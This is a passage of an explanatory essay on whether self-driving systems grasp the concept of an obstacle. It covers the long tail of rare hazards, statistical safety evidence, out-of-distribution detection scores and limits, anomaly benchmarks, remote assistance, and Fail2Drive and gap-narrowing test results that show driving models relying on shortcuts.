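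Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for decades that neural networks do well only on cases similar to their training examples. He often mentions a Tesla that was driving itself across an airfield in 2022 and hit a parked jet. A human driver would know to avoid a jet without being taught about jets. In a 2025 essay, he argued that language models still fail to build robust models of the world, pointing out that they can recite the rules of chess and then make illegal moves.

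Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, emphasizes abstraction, the ability to apply an idea to cases that look nothing alike. In *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (2025), she and her colleagues gave models visual puzzles built around simple concepts such as "inside" and "above", and asked for the rule as well as the answer. When the puzzles were written out as text, some models gave as many right answers as people did, but they relied more often than people on rules about surface features. This is the same worry as with the sign rule, but here the researchers could read the rule the model gave.

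Missy Cummings, an engineering professor and former US Navy pilot, has advised America's road safety regulator. In *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* (2023), she drew on accidents to argue that neither language models nor driverless cars understand a situation as a person does. They make statistical estimates, which she does not consider a substitute for judgement under uncertainty. A San Francisco crash that year fits her description. A Cruise robotaxi hit the back of an articulated bus because its software was predicting the bus's movement from the front section, which it could no longer see. The car had recognised the bus but did not respond properly to the rear section, which was slowing down directly ahead.

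### Building the concept in or learning it

These critics agree much more about the problem than about how to fix it. Marcus wants built-in structure. In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), he listed abilities that a machine should start with, including ways to represent objects, causes, paths and obstacles. Lake and colleagues wanted similar knowledge to be available early but didn't insist that it be innate. Cummings emphasizes testing and regulation more than a new design.

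Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, agrees that language models lack a proper model of the physical world, but expects networks to learn one from video. In *Intuitive Physics Understanding Emerges from Self-Supervised Pretraining on Natural Videos* (2025), he and his colleagues used the infant method, treating a network's prediction error as its surprise. A network trained to predict missing parts of ordinary videos could often tell possible events from impossible ones, though nobody had programmed it with a rule about solid objects. Others hope that pretraining on text and images will also supply the concept, since people have written so much about things that block roads and taken so many photographs of them.

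The biological evidence doesn't clearly favour either side. Rats that avoid a drop on first sight seem to have the ability built in. But Spelke also describes research on mice in which retinal cells produce waves of activity before the animals can see. The waves resemble the visual motion an animal sees as it moves, and may help to train the visual system. If so, some of what looks innate could be learned from data the body generates itself.

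### Three marks of the concept

Treating an obstacle as a relation implies three observable differences between how a car that has the concept would behave and how one that lacks it would.

- **Identity:** the response stays the same when an unfamiliar object replaces a familiar one.
- **Position:** the response changes when the same object moves out of the path, or when the path moves away from the object.
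- **Waiting:** the car stops and waits when there is no safe way round.

A fair swap has to keep the object's size, position, hardness and movement the same, so replacing a concrete block with a plastic bag would not count. One successful swap also proves little, and even 30 successes on randomly chosen unfamiliar kinds would not rule out a failure rate of one kind in ten, since a system with that rate would get all 30 right about 4% of the time.

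Each mark of the concept rules out a different kind of system that only appears to have it. A car that brakes only for listed types of object fails when it meets an unlisted one. A car that brakes for anything strange in view passes that test, but it also brakes for a sofa on the pavement, which is not in its way. A car that has learned to steer left around whatever is in its lane can pass both tests and still steer into oncoming traffic, because it has learned only a manoeuvre that usually goes with obstacles. Researchers have begun to run tests of this kind in simulators.

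Moving the box to one side in the infant study was something like the position test. Eleanor Gibson's comparison of a window and a surface also came close to that test, because the two had the same outline but only the surface was solid.

### Does a car need a concept at all?

Australian drivers know that kangaroos are obstacles, yet they hit thousands of them every year, often because one jumps out too late to avoid or the driver misjudges where it is going. Knowing to avoid the animal doesn't help a driver predict how far it will hop. This is a fair objection to using the Volvo case as proof that these systems lack the concept of an obstacle, since Pickett's main complaint was about distance. Driving into a parked jet in plain view is better evidence for the critics.

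Having a concept may also be a matter of degree. Margoni and colleagues describe babies of six and a half months who repeatedly saw a ball lowered into a container wider than the ball. When the experimenters then used a container half as wide as the ball, the babies showed no sign of noticing that the ball couldn't fit. Babies of that age normally notice, and they did again when the researchers changed the earlier scenes. Seeing one kind of example repeatedly had apparently led them to stop checking the width. If a baby can have a concept and fail to use it, one failure by a car doesn't show that the car lacks the concept entirely. The car may have learned a version that works for cones and vans but not yet for jets.

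The most serious objection is that the word "concept" may add nothing to a description of the behaviour. A simple program with an accurate map of occupied space could steer along any free path and stop when none was left. It would meet all three marks for solid objects, but few people would say that it understood anything. Anyone who accepts the marks must either accept that the program has the concept of an obstacle, at least for solid objects, or explain what else it needs.

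Mitchell's puzzles suggest that two systems can give the same correct answers by different rules. This will matter when they meet a case where those rules lead to different answers. For the simple program, that case could be a flooded dip or a cloud of steam. An engineer who thinks the program lacks something can therefore add such cases to the test without settling whether the program has the concept of an obstacle.

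## The view that a system must notice the unfamiliar and stop

A car whose training data included no floods can still stay out of a flooded dip if it detects that the scene is unfamiliar and stops. Some engineers think this ability matters more than training on more kinds of obstacle or measuring them better. They expect new kinds of event to keep turning up however long a company tests, so they think a car must be able to detect when a scene is unfamiliar and respond safely.

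People can sense that something is wrong and slow down before they know what the danger is. Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, gives an example in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*. He once saw a person at the side of the road and a dog in the middle, with room to drive between them. Something felt wrong, so he slowed down. Then he noticed that the dog was on its hind legs, straining against a cable leash that he couldn't see.

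### Why surprises may never run out

In *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018), Koopman compares two imaginary cases. In both, a car meets a dangerous surprise once every million miles, and its makers test it for a billion miles.

Suppose there are 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once every 100 million miles. The testers see each kind about ten times and, with luck, fix them all. Now suppose there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once every 100 billion miles. The testers again see about 1,000 surprises, but almost every one is a different kind, so they discover only 1% of the kinds. Even if they fix all of these, the car will still meet a surprise every 1.01 million miles.

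This calculation assumes that each fix removes only one kind of surprise, which supporters of varied training data would dispute. If training on sofas also helps a car avoid armchairs and mattresses, covering 100,000 kinds of surprise may take closer to a few hundred fixes.

Koopman argues that many surprises are new combinations of ordinary things. A car at a stop sign on a fixed pole should stop and then go, even if a pedestrian is resting a hand on the pole. But if a road worker is holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow". The person, the pole and the sign are all in the training data. Twenty yes-or-no features of a scene can combine in more than a million ways. *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, an online essay, argues that fixing one rare problem of this sort does nothing for the others. Koopman concluded in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*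 (2018) that cars will need "a way to detect that they are encountering a surprise".

### How many miles would be enough?

Even without counting kinds of surprise, it takes a great deal of driving to show that a car is safe. Let p be the chance of a death per mile. The chance of driving n miles without a death is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the death rate is below p, a car needs a record so good that it would occur at most 5% of the time if the rate were p:

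(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock applied this to the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. They calculated that 275 million miles without a death would be needed, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Estimating a death rate of that size to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

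Fleets have grown since then. Waymo's nearly 200 million miles are not far short of the smaller figure, but they are a small fraction of the larger one. But in the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Koopman (2025) warned that any software update or change on the roads may invalidate earlier experience. Another contributor objected to treating mileage as the only evidence, because developers take many precautions before a car reaches the road. The contributor thought it more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to the confidence developers already had.

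### The chance that the next hazard is new

A log of past hazards can help engineers estimate how often new kinds will appear. The method, called Good–Turing estimation, comes from the wartime codebreaking of Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good:

chance that the next hazard is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / hazards logged

If 200 of 10,000 logged hazards are of kinds seen only once, the chance that the next hazard will be of a new kind is about 2%. If any one of the 10,000 had come last, it would have been new at the time only if the log contained no other hazard of its kind, which is true of 200 of them. The next hazard should be about as likely to be new as the last one.

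This estimate would usually distinguish Koopman's two cases. With 100 kinds of surprise, a log of 1,000 surprises would probably contain no kind seen only once, so the estimate would be zero. With 100,000 kinds, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises would each be the only one of their kind in the log, so the estimate would be about 99%.

The estimate is uncertain, though. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) uses, for comparison, a formula that gives an upper limit with 95% confidence. For 10,000 hazards, this limit is about five percentage points above the estimate, so the true chance in the example could be as high as 7%. The limit is valid only if engineers choose the size of the log in advance. If they keep checking and stop as soon as the figure looks good, they may stop too early. Li and colleagues developed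 a method that allows repeated checks and tested it on records of AI coding agents, whose failures they had sorted into 538 kinds. The method needed 3,045 sessions on average to establish that the chance of a new kind of failure in the next session was below 10%.

The result also depends on what counts as a kind. A log will soon seem complete if it records only "animal", but not if it distinguishes a kangaroo hopping at dusk from one standing at noon. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, found this effect in data from wearable motion sensors. When they divided the data finely by activity, sensor angle and intensity of movement, they estimated that about 95% of what a device would encounter fell into categories with fewer than five examples. The 2% figure also doesn't indicate how dangerous a new hazard would be.

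### Scoring how familiar an input is

Good–Turing estimation applies to a fleet's future encounters as a whole, but a car on the road has to detect whether the image it has just received is unfamiliar. The simplest way is to use the output of its own classifier.

A classifier first calculates a raw score, f, for each class on its list. A function called softmax then turns the K scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

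probability of class i = e^(fᵢ) / (e^(f₁) + e^(f₂) + … + e^(f_K))

A classifier's maximum softmax score is the highest probability it assigns to any class. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed treating a low score as a sign of an unfamiliar input. They tested this on a network trained on small photographs of ten kinds of object. A random familiar photograph scored higher than a random photograph from an unrelated collection of scenes 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The method did much worse when the unfamiliar material resembled the training data. For a network trained to label parts of speech in newspaper articles, the figure for blog posts was 61%.

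Softmax also discards useful information. Suppose a detector with four classes gives a moose raw scores of 12, 6, 5 and 5, and gives an unfamiliar object 7, 1, 0 and 0. The differences between the scores are the same, so both objects get a maximum softmax score of 99.6%. The energy score keeps the overall level:

E = −log(e^(f₁) + e^(f₂) + … + e^(f_K))

The energy score is −12.0 for the moose and −7.0 for the other object, and the higher score suggests that the other object is unfamiliar. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) proposed this score in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* because ordinary training tends to lower the energy of the training examples. In one real example from the paper, a familiar and an unfamiliar picture had nearly identical softmax scores of 1.0 and 0.99, but their energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

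Liu and colleagues compared the two scores on six collections of unfamiliar pictures, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar ones. The softmax score wrongly accepted 51% of the unfamiliar pictures on average, and the energy score accepted 33%. Both error rates would be far too high for a car. The energy detector would also flag 5% of familiar pictures, or one false alarm every two seconds at ten pictures a second.

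When the researchers also trained the network to give high energies to a large, varied collection of other pictures, it wrongly accepted only 3.3% of the unfamiliar ones. This is a big improvement, but like varied training data, it requires engineers to supply examples of strange things. *TriScore* (2026) refines the score by subtracting each class's average before calculating the energy, because some classes get higher raw scores than others whatever the evidence.

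### Why a network can be confident about something new

A classifier with a fixed list of classes has to divide all its probability among them. If "large animal" fits a kangaroo much better than "vehicle", "cyclist" or "pedestrian" does, the network can assign almost all the probability to "large animal" even if the fit is poor. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that a network trained on handwritten digits classified random noise with an average confidence of 91%.

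Distance from the training data can even raise a network's confidence. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves this for networks built from ReLU, a common function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Such a network divides the possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every raw score changes at a constant rate as the input moves in a straight line. An input that keeps moving away in one direction eventually enters a region that extends forever. From there, the gap between the top score and the others almost always grows without limit. With two classes, a gap of 2 gives a confidence of 88% and a gap of 10 gives 99.995%.

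The energy score doesn't necessarily solve this, because if the top raw score also rises, the energy falls and the input looks more familiar.

Hein and colleagues' theorem shows that a network won't automatically become less confident as its inputs become stranger, though they note that it doesn't apply directly to photographs, because pixel brightness has a maximum. They also trained networks to give low-confidence predictions on random noise, which lowered the networks' confidence on some other unfamiliar pictures too.

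### What a detector cannot learn

Better scores for detecting unfamiliar inputs can't remove every error. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and Liu, 2024) proves that in several settings no learning method can be relied on to approach the best possible detector, however much familiar data it gets.

Suppose a dark shape at dusk could be either a moose, which was in the training data, or a kangaroo, which was not. The best detector would accept the shape as familiar in a country without kangaroos and flag it as unfamiliar in a country full of them. But the training data contains only moose in both cases, so the same training produces the same detector for both countries, and it must be wrong in one of them.

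*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) shows that learning to detect unfamiliar inputs can fail even when they never look like familiar ones. One way to understand this is that a gap in the training data may contain either something unfamiliar or something familiar but rare, and we can't tell which from the data.

These results rule out a detector that works for every possible kind of novelty, but a detector could still work for most objects that fall off lorries. Fang and colleagues say that some of the conditions behind their impossibility theorems may not hold in practice, and the 2025 paper gives learning methods for the cases where detection is possible.

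### Finding strange objects on the road

Researchers test detectors for driving on road images in which people have marked the unusual objects pixel by pixel. An early collection, Lost and Found, shows small objects, such as boxes, deliberately placed on the road. A later benchmark, *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (2021), includes a version of Lost and Found and adds two tasks.

RoadAnomaly21 uses pictures from the internet, and the detector has to find any object, anywhere in the scene, whose type isn't in its training classes. RoadObstacle21 covers only the drivable area ahead, where any object counts as an obstacle whether or not its type is known. According to *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2023), the makers of RoadObstacle21 placed objects on seven types of road in Germany and Switzerland and photographed them by day in clear weather. RoadObstacle21 is closer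 to what a car needs, because an anomaly such as a strange statue beside the road isn't in the car's way.

The detector gives every pixel a score for strangeness. One common measure, average precision, is high when the highest-scoring pixels belong to the marked objects. Random guessing scores the objects' share of the picture, which might be 0.1%. Another measure is the share of ordinary pixels that the detector wrongly flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the marked ones. In a picture with two million ordinary pixels, a 1% error rate means 20,000 wrongly flagged pixels, enough to cover a square 141 pixels wide.

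A score based on pixels can also be high when a detector misses an entire object. If a picture contains a sofa of 10,000 pixels and a brick of 100, a detector that finds the whole sofa and none of the brick still finds 99% of the objects' pixels.

The leading methods of 2021 had difficulty with the new benchmark, and newer ones use more context. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026), for example, combines information about the road with CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text. It also compares methods by what they require, such as retraining the car's main vision network or training on examples of strange objects. A method that requires such examples may do worse on objects unlike them.

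Zhang and colleagues found that the task is also hard in three dimensions, using occupancy networks, though results are improving. *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation* (2025) moves the task from single pictures to video, which is closer to what a moving car receives. But a benchmark of recorded scenes still can't show whether a car would stop in time.

### Limiting where the car drives

Engineers can also reduce the number of surprises by limiting where and when a car drives. Its operational design domain is the set of roads, weather and other conditions in which it is meant to work. A robotaxi company might exclude snow, motorways and unlit roads, and its cars should stop safely if snow begins to fall. These limits work well for conditions that a car can measure or look up, but they can't rule out unexpected obstacles, such as a sofa on a city street.

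For hazards within those limits, engineers follow ISO 21448, an international standard on dangers that arise without a malfunction. A hop can cause a wrong distance estimate even when every sensor and computer in the car is working as designed. Under the standard, the hop is a triggering condition, meaning something that turns a limitation of the system into dangerous behaviour.

Engineers list the limitations and look for conditions that could expose them. *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023) describes two of the standard's tools for this. One works backwards from a failure to its possible causes. The other explores how the system and its surroundings interact, for cases engineers don't yet understand well. Engineers then fix the problems they find and repeat the process. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks*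 (2023) explains that each round should leave fewer hazardous scenarios, both known and unknown.

Koopman's 100,000 kinds of surprise are a problem for this process too. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) argues that if there are many kinds of dangerous event, each very rare, finding enough of them may cost too much. A company could fix every known hazard and wrongly conclude that its car is safe. A 2019 revision added monitoring of cars in use, which helps engineers find hazards they missed, but only after the car is on the road.

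### Stopping and asking for help

In his 2018 talk, Koopman proposed dividing the driving software in two. A complex "doer", which may be a neural network, drives the car. A much simpler "checker" contains a description of safe behaviour and triggers a safe response if the doer departs from it. Engineers can then concentrate their most rigorous work on the checker. But the checker still needs accurate information about the surroundings, and Koopman considered perception the hardest part to make trustworthy.

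The safe response is often a minimal-risk stop, in which the car stops in the safest place it can reach. That might be a parking bay, the hard shoulder or, if nothing better is available, its own lane with the hazard lights on. The car can then contact a remote assistant, a person who looks at its camera images and advises it.

*Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance* (Koopman, 2026) sets out the conditions for remote help to work. The car must notice the problem and reduce the danger by itself, then reach a skilled person who is free. That person must understand the scene and have the authority to act. Koopman estimates elsewhere that understanding a complex scene could take tens of seconds or longer. At 50 kilometres an hour a car covers about 140 metres in ten seconds, so it usually has to slow down or stop before any help arrives.

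A remote assistant can also be wrong. On 12 January 2026 in Austin, Texas, a robotaxi reached a stopped school bus with its red lights on and its stop signs out. Its software sent an assistant in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered no, and the robotaxi drove past the bus. The car had requested help at the right moment, but the answer made its behaviour worse.

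Surges in demand are another weakness. Suppose 1,000 cars each need help once every five hours and each call takes two minutes. On average, about seven assistants will be busy, so a staff of 20 should normally be more than enough. But if a power cut puts out the traffic lights and all 1,000 cars call at once, those 20 people will need 100 minutes to answer everyone. Koopman nevertheless thinks that robotaxis outside tightly limited settings need remote assistants, and that the assistants' employers should treat the job as critical to safety.

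### When stopping is the wrong response

A stopped car can be a hazard too. A driver behind may hit it, and stopping on a railway crossing or in front of a fire station creates a new danger. Robotaxis have also blocked streets by stopping where they shouldn't.

Under the earlier rule for braking, the more harm a needless stop would do, the more likely the danger must be before a car stops. In the fast lane of a motorway, a needless stop might do a third as much harm as carrying on into a real danger, so the car should stop only if the chance of danger is above 25%, instead of the 1% in the earlier example. Slowing down usually does less harm than stopping, so the car should respond as Koopman did when he saw the dog, slowing down at a lower chance of danger and stopping only if that chance rises.

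A system that stops for anything unfamiliar would also make many needless stops, because most new things are harmless. A car may pass a new advertisement, an oddly painted van and a person in a dinosaur costume in one afternoon. If there are 1,000 harmless novelties for every dangerous one, even a perfect novelty detector will produce 1,000 needless alarms for each useful one. Supporters can reply that the car should respond only to unfamiliar things in or near its path, as in RoadObstacle21. That would rule out the advertisement and most oddly painted vans, but not a plastic bag in the lane. An alarm is also useless if it doesn't change how the car drives, and some driving models keep going even when their uncertainty is high.

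### Unfamiliar things that look familiar

The hardest failures to prevent are those that trigger no alarm. Koopman's team found that an early vision system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because it had not been trained on rain or roadworks. If such a system confidently identifies a person in a yellow raincoat as a road sign, its detector may not flag anything unusual. Koopman says that learned systems tend to be overconfident in these cases, and that getting a robotaxi to recognise when it needs help is "far from a solved problem". Pal and colleagues add that a system may encounter very few inputs that look strange and still perform badly on many that are normal but rare.

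One reply is to use evidence that doesn't come from the classifier. The hopping kangaroo might look like an ordinary large animal in every picture, but a simple program could flag the impossible jumps in its estimated distance without needing any footage of kangaroos. A separate set of sensors, such as the radar and lidar in Mobileye's design, provides another check, because if the camera system shows a clear road and the lidar detects a solid object, at least one of them is wrong.

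Such checks work only when an error produces a contradiction. Wet concrete can look like ordinary road in every camera frame, and the lidar will correctly measure it as flat.

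## Tests that change only the obstacle

To test whether a driving model has learned what an obstacle is, researchers can replace the obstacle and leave the rest of the scene unchanged. If the model steers around a parked car but hits a stack of furniture in the same place, it has probably learned to avoid parked cars rather than obstacles in general. Two groups have run such tests in the CARLA simulator, and most of the models they tested reacted more to familiar arrangements of objects than to a blocked path.

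### How Fail2Drive works

Gerstenecker and colleagues released their benchmark, Fail2Drive, in April 2026. It has 100 pairs of routes, averaging 219 metres per route, in a simulated area of 100 square kilometres with suburbs, factories and countryside. Both routes in a pair have the same road, traffic and destination, but one is an ordinary CARLA route and the other contains a single change. Nobody may train a model on the changed scenes or the new objects. Pretraining on ordinary photographs is allowed, so a model's training data may already include pictures of new objects such as elephants.

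The 17 kinds of change fall into four groups. The first puts harmless things near the car's path, such as roadworks beside the lane. The second replaces something the car should slow or stop for, such as a pedestrian, with something unfamiliar. The third puts unfamiliar things in the lane for the car to steer round. The fourth requires behaviour that was rare or absent in the training scenarios, such as waiting at a road that is blocked from side to side. Together, the groups cover identity, position and waiting, the three marks of having the concept of an obstacle.

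The benchmark uses two measures. The driving score, out of 100, multiplies the share of the route that the car completes by a penalty for collisions and other infractions. The success rate is the share of routes that the car handles correctly, however badly it fails on the others. Gerstenecker and colleagues combine the two in a harmonic mean:

combined score = 2 × driving score × success rate / (driving score + success rate)

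The combined score stays close to the lower of the two figures, and it is zero if the car never succeeds. On the ordinary routes, for example, SimLingo had a driving score of 82.6 and a success rate of 79.3%, for a combined score of 80.9. On the changed routes, it had a driving score of 71.7 and a success rate of 55.0%, for a combined score of 62.2. The drop is 18.7 points, or 23.1% of the original score. All the drops below are percentages of the original score.

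### The overall results

Gerstenecker and colleagues tested seven learned models. Their average success rate was 63% on the ordinary routes and 48% on the changed ones, and the models' individual drops averaged 22.8%.

Three of the models drove poorly even on ordinary routes, which makes their percentages hard to interpret. One of them, UniAD, improved by 84% at steering round things when the things became unfamiliar, but only because its combined score rose from about 7 to 13. The researchers therefore based their closer analysis on the four strongest models:

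- HiP-AD drives with six cameras.
- SimLingo drives with one front camera. It is a vision-language-action model, which means that it is built on a pretrained image-and-text model and outputs driving actions.
- TransFuser++ combines a camera with lidar.
- PlanT 2.0 is the privileged planner that gets exact object positions from the simulator.

| Group | Example of a change | Ordinary partner route | Average drop | Average score after the change |
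|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring harmless things | Roadworks beside the lane | Mostly the same road without them | 4.4% | 86 |
| Slowing or stopping for unfamiliar things | An animal crosses | A pedestrian crosses | 7.2% | 76 |
| Steering round unfamiliar things | Odd objects in the lane | A parked car or standard roadworks | 33.6% | 41 |
| New behaviour | The whole road is blocked | Mostly an open road | 53.6% | 39 |

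The largest drop, 53.6%, reflects the difficulty of the task as well as its novelty, because in most of the new-behaviour pairs the partner route has nothing the car must react to. A familiar kind of blocked road would have been a fairer comparison, but the standard scenarios contain only obstacles that a car can get past.

The steering group is a cleaner comparison because both routes have an obstacle. The four models already averaged only about 62 on the ordinary routes. Changing the obstacle lowered their scores to almost the same level as in the new-behaviour group.

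### Blocked roads and a painted wall

In the fully blocked scenes, trucks, vans or hay bales close the road completely. The car should stop and wait until the simulator removes them after 60 seconds. TransFuser++ had the smallest drop, 26.7%, but it still didn't stop reliably. In one run it detected a vehicle across the road and planned to continue at full speed. PlanT 2.0 had the largest drop, 69.5%, although it had the exact position of everything in its way. Gerstenecker and colleagues think it had overfitted to the sizes and positions of the objects in its training data.

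A more extreme version puts a large wall across the road. In four cases out of five, the wall has a life-size picture of a road on it. All four models fell from a combined score of about 100 to zero.

The picture fooled SimLingo, which planned a path along the printed road and correctly identified a car in the picture. But the picture can't explain the whole result. The remaining wall was brick, and a score of zero means that no model handled that one either. PlanT 2.0 has no camera, so it could not see the picture, and TransFuser++'s lidar detects a printed wall as a flat surface a few metres ahead. In another run, SimLingo changed lanes in response to a wall but still hit it because the wall crossed both lanes. It could try to steer around an obstacle in its lane but apparently could not recognise that the whole road was blocked.

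The models also had trouble with pedestrians walking along the lane ahead of them. A car should follow slowly or overtake safely, much as it would with a cyclist. SimLingo's score fell from 98.5 to 19.7, and it hit someone in 87% of cases. It also generates text descriptions of what it is doing, and these often mentioned following a car or a cyclist that wasn't there. It slowed down, but usually too little to avoid a collision when the pedestrians paused.

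### Roadworks without the sign or the cones

The steering group includes the most direct test of whether a model responds to the space ahead being occupied. The researchers placed objects in the lane in arrangements that CARLA doesn't normally contain, and the car had to drive round them. TransFuser++ scored 23, and the other three models scored between 11 and 12. The objects were often large and plainly visible in both camera images and lidar readings. Many came from the same collection as CARLA's usual objects, so an unfamiliar style of graphics doesn't explain the low scores well. In footage that Landymore describes, one car drives into a parked fire engine at full speed, and another stops in front of a playground slide and then hits it.

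Smaller changes could be just as damaging. A standard CARLA roadworks site has a large warning sign and a set of cones. Gerstenecker and colleagues removed one or the other and left the lane blocked:

- Without the sign, TransFuser++ fell from 33 to zero.
- Without the cones, PlanT 2.0 fell from 100 to zero, although the sign was still there.

SimLingo's score fell from 76 to 56, so it relied less on any one part of the site. The researchers suspect that TransFuser++ had learned the pattern a standard site makes in lidar readings.

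This closely resembles the earlier toy example, in which a car learned to swerve at a sign because every blocked lane had one. TransFuser++ behaved much like that car. PlanT 2.0 had learned a different shortcut, which also fits the standard scenes perfectly. A developer who tested both on the standard site would have had no reason to suspect that they used different cues.

The exact numbers matter less than the pattern because the samples are small. The 100 pairs cover 17 kinds of change, which is about six routes per kind, and each model drove every route three times. The result for one alteration, such as removing the sign, may come from only one or two routes. A fall from 100 to zero is hard to attribute to chance, but TransFuser++'s fall from 33 could easily involve only a few runs.

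Turning a parked car to an unusual angle did less harm. TransFuser++ and HiP-AD often predicted that the car was at the angle CARLA normally uses, regardless of its actual angle, but they could still drive around it. A model can be wrong about an obstacle's shape and still avoid it if there is enough room.

### Animals

The animals are the closest equivalent to Volvo's kangaroo in these tests. Fail2Drive adds 17 animated species that can replace a pedestrian in any CARLA scenario. Gerstenecker and colleagues discuss deer, zebras, pigs and crocodiles, and Landymore describes footage in which the car runs down an elephant. A pedestrian crosses in front of the car on the ordinary route and an animal crosses on the paired route, but the correct response is the same on both.

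Standard CARLA has no animals, so a detector trained there has no class for them. TransFuser++ and HiP-AD were more likely to respond correctly to animals with a humanlike structure, such as deer and zebras. HiP-AD tended to classify an animal as a pedestrian when its legs were clearly visible and looked like a person's, and it drew the bounding box around the legs. The two models often misclassified or ignored compact animals such as pigs and crocodiles.

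A car that mistakes a deer for a pedestrian will still brake, but it is responding to the deer's long legs. Everything that crossed the road in its training data had two long legs, so this shortcut worked there. It fails on an animal that is closer to the ground but just as much in the way.

It is hard to guess how these detectors would respond to a kangaroo, which is tall with long hind legs when it stands and compact when it crouches to graze. Pickett complained that its outline keeps changing, so a detector might find it in some frames and lose it in others. The animal test wouldn't reproduce Volvo's distance problem, though, because it changes what crosses the road, not how distance is measured.

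Slowing for animals was among the milder failures. The models lost only 7.2% on average in the group of tests that includes animals, and Gerstenecker and colleagues see this as a promising sign that the models had learned a fairly general link between something ahead and slowing down. Braking is also easier than steering around an obstacle, because the car doesn't have to find a free path, check for oncoming traffic and return to its lane.

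The paper gives no separate score for animals, however, so the average could hide a large drop for them. If the group's five kinds of change counted equally and the other four caused no drop, the score for animals could have fallen by about 36%. The real figure is probably lower, because some of the other changes did cause failures. SimLingo and PlanT 2.0 had noticeably more collisions when an ordinary car, rather than an emergency vehicle, ignored the right of way. They had apparently learned that only emergency vehicles do this.

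A lower score doesn't always mean dangerous driving. When the researchers covered parts of stop signs with snow or stickers, SimLingo's stop-sign infractions rose from 6% to 33% of scenes. SimLingo still recognised the signs, but it stopped too far before the line, which CARLA penalises.

### Editing what a planner is told

A model that drives from cameras can fail because it didn't detect the obstacle. PlanT 2.0 mostly avoids this problem because its input is a list of boxes, each with a type, position, size, direction and speed, plus a simple map of the road. Gerstenecker and colleagues built it in November 2025, partly because such a list is easy to edit. They could move a barrier by changing a few numbers and immediately see how the planned path changed.

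They tried three edits on a roadworks scene that PlanT 2.0 normally handled:

- They moved the whole site to the opposite lane. PlanT 2.0 still swerved, as if the site were in its own lane.
- They moved the site to the right of its lane. PlanT 2.0 changed its path again, although nothing was in the way.
- They put the site back in the lane and removed the cones behind the warning sign. PlanT 2.0 planned to drive straight into it.

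The first two edits test position, and PlanT 2.0 failed both. It also failed when the obstacle stayed in place and only the cones disappeared. These tests examined planned paths, so they did not show whether the car would correct itself once it was moving. Fail2Drive examined this with closed-loop tests, in which PlanT 2.0 made a full evasive manoeuvre around roadworks beside its lane and swerved for a single mailbox on the centre line, roughly where a cone would stand.

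PlanT 2.0's ordinary scores revealed none of this. On Bench2Drive's familiar scenarios, its driving score was 92.4, the highest of any learned planner at the time.

PlanT 2.0's makers blame the small variety of obstacles in its training data, and the way that data was produced supports their explanation. PlanT 2.0 learned to copy a rule-based program, known as the expert, which changes lanes in almost the same way every time. The expert makes mistakes, but the training data contains only its successful drives.

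PlanT 2.0 learned other shortcuts by imitating the expert. The expert begins to pull out only when the oncoming lane is clear, so in the training data a car at an angle is always free to go. When the researchers turned PlanT 2.0's car by 10 to 15 degrees, its planned speed jumped to normal driving speed, even with traffic coming towards it. When they moved the car closer to an obstacle than the expert would ever get, the model didn't turn sharply enough and planned a path through the obstacle. After a crash it often kept accelerating, because the training data contained no crashes.

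Low variety is a plausible explanation, but Gerstenecker and colleagues didn't test it by training a second version on more kinds of obstacle. The planner also had exact but incomplete information. Its list left out fences, and it omitted pedestrians who were standing still because otherwise the car and a pedestrian could wait for each other forever. In Fail2Drive, a pedestrian who paused in the lane may therefore have dropped off the list just before PlanT 2.0 arrived.

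### A gap that gets narrower

Fail2Drive compares two versions of a scene, whereas *Beyond Infraction Scores* (Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby, 2026) changes one measurement in small steps to find where a model's behaviour changes. At each step, the paper estimates the model's commitment, which is the chance that it tries to get through, and its competence, which is the chance that it gets through without touching anything. A model whose decisions reflect its limits should stop trying at about the width where it starts to fail.

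In their main test, the researchers parked two cars on opposite sides of the road. They narrowed the gap between the cars in 12 steps, from 3.64 metres to nothing, and tested each model three times at each width. The test car was 1.84 metres wide. Allowing for mirrors and some clearance, the researchers counted any gap under 2.3 metres as blocked, so each model had 12 runs in which the right decision was to stop.

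| Model | Runs in which it stopped, out of 12 | Average driving score in those 12 runs |
|---|---|---|
| TransFuser++ | 12 | 40.6 |
| TFv6 | 12 | 39.1 |
| Rule-based expert | 12 | 37.8 |
| HiP-AD | 11 | 39.2 |
| PlanT 2.0 | 3 | 44.0 |
| SimLingo | 0 | 52.2 |
| BridgeDrive | 0 | 36.1 |

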